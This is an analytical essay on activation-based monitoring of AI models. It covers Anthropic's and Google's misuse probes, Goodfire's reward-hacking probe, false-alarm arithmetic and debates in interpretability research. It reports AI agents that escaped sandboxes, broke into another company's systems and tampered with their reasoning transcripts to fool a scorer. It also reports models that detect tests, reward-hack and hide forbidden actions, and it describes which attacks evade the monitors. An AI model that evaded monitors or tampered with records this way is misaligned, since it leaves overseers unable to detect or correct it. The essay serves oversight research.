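Describing activations in words takes too much compute to do for every token of a long session. The activation monitors that Anthropic and Google have built for live traffic are much simpler probes that look for misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or hacking. They show that monitoring activations at scale can take little compute. However, they weren't designed to identify capabilities, and they mostly respond to the topic of an exchange and the user's apparent intent.

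### Why companies want internal signals

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that this works better than checking only a model's actions, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. According to the paper, a company could therefore get the same ability and better monitoring by replacing a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, but it would pay more for computing.

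Newer models seem harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that reading the written reasoning is a less reliable check on GPT-6 Astra than it was on GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither comparison shows how many cases a monitor would miss, and a model that can reason silently won't necessarily do so when it misbehaves.

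The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described written reasoning as a fragile opportunity to monitor models in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), and warned that technical and commercial pressures could end it. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable, whether it uses text or activations, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of changing its behaviour.

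In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI and relied on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, plus the agents' message board. The agents had researched how to fake or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR judged that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful tampering, all of it small, but couldn't rule out better-hidden cases.

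Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's report or OpenAI's. METR could not query the main model afterwards, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either, so there is no evidence about whether a probe would have raised an alarm. Monitoring the written reasoning might have been enough. OpenAI believes its usual system, which wasn't running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The incident is therefore weak evidence that text monitoring fails, and better evidence that agents will sometimes try to alter the text a monitor depends on. Editing a transcript afterwards doesn't change the activations that produced it.

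### Anthropic's monitor for weapons requests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) added a linear probe that uses activations from all layers of the answering model. The probe gives a score at every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

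The training examples are artificial exchanges based on a written set of rules, the "constitution". A text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each exchange as a whole, but the probe has to score an exchange before it is finished. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to ask about a weapon, ordinary training would push the probe to score the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful.

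Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to avoid this. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} (w \cdot x_{t-k} + b)$$

They then gave each position a weight in the loss that grows with its score:

$$q_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

If tokens in the opening score −4 and tokens in a later passage score 3, each token in the later passage gets $e^7$, or about 1,100, times as much weight. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, any token it confidently scores as harmful gets a large weight and a large penalty.

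The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Reading 46 layers with 4,096 numbers per activation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information from a model. They set each classifier's cut-off so that it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats in a test set. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, nearly as few as against a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. An attack succeeded only if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe never flagged it, so the probe could have missed more than 1.4% of the harmful answers.

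Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. The text classifiers' scores also agreed more with each other than with the probe's scores. The activations may therefore contain useful information that a separate text classifier misses. But the text classifiers may agree more partly because they are similar kinds of model.

In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier. The decision depends on a weighted sum of the two scores. The table compares this system with three that use only text classifiers. A high-risk weakness is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

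| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses far less compute than the older one. The evidence that it protects better is weaker, because testers made fewer attempts on it. At the older system's rate, they would have expected to find about 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The refusal rate also improved less than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier published system, but their own version of the older system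 refused only 0.073%. Both other text-only systems refused less than the final one.

In a trial alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the final system's probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

This monitor detects harmful content within a subject, not a capability. Its labels depend entirely on the text of the exchange. If a model confidently gave instructions that didn't work, the probe might well flag them, just as a signal for exploit writing might respond to a weak model's broken code. Topic probably accounts for part of the score, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. OpenAI's comparable system explicitly checks first whether content is related to biology, then passes the content that is to a classifier that uses more compute.

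Some attacks reduce the capability that the attacker wants to use. In one kind, the attacker scatters a request across a piece of code and asks the model to reassemble it and answer in a disguised format. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A monitor can therefore be useful even if people can evade it, because evading it may leave them with a less capable model. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

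### Why most alerts about rare harm are false

A very low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its alerts are real:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.083$$

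The same monitor would look much better if the thing it detects were more common:

| How common the category is | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |

This would hardly affect a hospital counting how often its model summarises, but it is a serious problem for the capabilities in OpenAI's framework, because nearly all users are doing something unrelated to them.

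A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it kept 95% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, about 86 real and 20 false alerts would remain, so 81% would be real. It would help much less if the same features, such as technical vocabulary in a harmless biology question, caused false alerts at both stages.

Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of traffic, or 500 exchanges in every million. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of those 500 refusals could be correct, even if the system caught every harmful exchange. The real rate of harm could be different, and we can't infer it from the refusal rate alone.

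### Google's probes for cyber attacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data include attack requests labelled by security experts, conversations that gradually become malicious, and ordinary traffic. They also include harmless questions that resemble attack requests, such as how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach, which is a sensible way to reduce false alarms.

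Users can give Gemini prompts of up to about a million tokens, and training on prompts that long cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues therefore wanted probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. A linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt can't do this. If 200 attack tokens score 5 each and the other tokens in a 900,000-token prompt score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 that the harmless text would score alone.

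Their chosen probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This stops harmless text from diluting the signal of an attack, but it gives a long prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the probe 59% of the time. One design that took maximums similarly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

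The table gives error rates as percentages. In the last column, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt and classifies it.

| Test prompts | Averaging linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.20 | 11.48 | 19.67 |
| Long prompts full of harmless code | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
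| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Requests inside long prompts | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Conversations that become malicious | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The chosen probe is impressive for its cost, which is less than a ten-thousandth that of running a language model on the prompt. But it missed over a quarter of the malicious conversations and 42% of the requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of this probe outperforms all the language models, but it would be fairer to say that it is about as good. Flash had a slightly lower overall error, at 2.04% against 2.50% for the variant, on a measure that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, and the margins of error are wide.

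If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of the probe's alerts would be real, given its false-alarm rate on ordinary coding prompts and its miss rate on short requests. This is a good reason to use the probe as a first stage. Kramár and colleagues had it defer to Flash on the roughly 8% of prompts with intermediate scores. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error again overlap.

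Google has since deployed misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, and these experiments informed their design. The error rates in the table come from test prompts, though, so they don't measure how the deployed probes perform on live traffic.

Of the three things a signal might show, these probes come closest to detecting the capability a request calls for. Even this overstates what they detect, because the labels separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and both can require the same capability. Someone who asks for help exploiting a flaw on their own test server needs much the same capability from the model as a criminal does. The probes also examine only the prompt, so they can't detect an agent that decides for itself to break into a server.

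The chosen probe flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts, so it still partly responds to the subject. Flash had the same weakness, but worse, which suggests that harmless and harmful security prompts are hard to tell apart from the prompt by any method.

### Goodfire's monitor for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by stealing an answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three agent benchmarks. The definition can also include reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a memorized solution when the instructions were to solve the problem, so the percentages don't mean that most attempts involved stealing answers or exploiting bugs.

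The researchers wrote simple examples of code and found a direction in activation space by subtracting one average activation from another, the method Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used for trivia. They then built probes to detect the signal. Goodfire reports that the probes found cases that language models missed when reading the chain of thought, and that the probes worked well beyond their training data. Using a probe also avoids having a second model read everything, which matters when there are many transcripts. Anthropic's recent investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million.

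To check what the direction meant, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another described an AI system that hid information in images to cheat at converting aerial photographs into maps. These are good signs that the direction represents an idea broader than a few coding tricks, but they also show that it responds to text *about* cheating. A model reviewing an article on cheating might therefore trigger an alert without cheating itself. Natural language autoencoders made a similar error when they confused discussions of evaluations with a model's belief that it was being evaluated.

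Reward hacking is a behaviour rather than a capability. A model that solves a programming task honestly and one that rigs the tests may both use the ability to write code, so a monitor for that ability should respond to both. Goodfire's probes are meant to distinguish the honest model from the cheating one. They come closer than the Anthropic or Google monitors to detecting an agent that attacks a test server on its own initiative, but they would detect the cheating, not the exploit-writing. If someone openly asked for the exploit, there might be no cheating to detect.

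False alarms are less of a problem for this monitor, at least during training, because reward hacking can be common there. When half of all attempts involve reward hacking, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would be right in about 95% of its alerts. A false alarm also does less harm, since the proposed responses are to pause a training run or repair a faulty task, whereas a false alarm in a product interrupts someone's work.

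### Missed cases in live use

Staff can review the exchanges that a monitor flags to find out which alerts were mistaken, but they seldom learn which harmful exchanges it missed, because nothing draws attention to them. The flag rate doesn't reveal these misses either, since it might fall because attackers have found a reliable way around the monitor or because they have given up.

Reviewers can look for missed cases by reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges, but the sample has to be large. In the base-rate example, the monitor missed ten harmful exchanges in a million, or about one in 100,000 of those it didn't flag. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged exchanges for a 95% chance that the sample included even one harmful exchange. They might also fail to recognise it if the request was disguised well enough to get past a classifier.

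Companies therefore rely on testers who deliberately attack the system and who know which of their attempts were harmful. Such testing covers only the methods the testers try. In paid testing of two Anthropic text classifiers run in sequence, nobody found a single attack that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside that programme later found such attacks, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

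Monitors for an agent's own misbehaviour are even harder to test this way, because researchers can't always produce realistic examples on demand. They can train models to misbehave and check whether a monitor detects it, but a deployed model may misbehave in the same way for different reasons and with different activations.

### From full explanations to targeted tools

The two companies with the best-documented monitors have also changed what their interpretability researchers work on. For years, researchers in mechanistic interpretability mainly aimed to reverse-engineer a network completely, by splitting it into understandable parts and explaining how they interact. A complete explanation would come close to the capability map needed for oversight.

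In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that they had moved away from this goal, for several reasons. They were disappointed by the progress of the ambitious work, including their own, and most techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act as agents. SAEs still left a large reconstruction error that showed no sign of going away. Models could also compensate for ablations, which made the results hard to interpret.

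Nanda and colleagues now start from a practical problem and choose a "proxy task", a test on current models that shows whether a method helps with that problem. They try the simplest methods first. They say they learned little in the first six months after Bricken and colleagues' 2023 results about whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could make activations readable in general. They learned more by testing the specific prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

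The main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but only because it had become much better at recognising them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This is one of the few interpretability experiments to have changed the result of an assessment. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not beat it.

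Anthropic announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the decline in monitorability. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. Basic science remains on the team's list. Anthropic's researchers have also kept developing older tools, and the June 2026 *Circuits Updates* includes work on a new kind of SAE. They used natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

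One critic of the change, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, practical steps. Both may be right about the history of science, which makes it a poor guide to how one team should spend the next two years. In his blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric, rather than take a middle ground.

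Cammarata makes a more specific case for the older programme. If neurons are already mostly readable, researchers could study a model's own neurons and circuits directly, without first using a second network to extract features, and have AI agents run many experiments. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire.

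For capability-level oversight, the strongest reason to continue ambitious interpretability research is that it could be more complete than targeted probes, which can miss any method left out of their training examples. Researchers who understood how a model writes code could, in principle, work out which methods it has available and check that it is using none of them. Nanda and colleagues accept that more ambitious goals might be achievable with time and investment, but argue that an additional researcher can do more good elsewhere. The Gemini and Claude probes support that argument for catching misuse this year.
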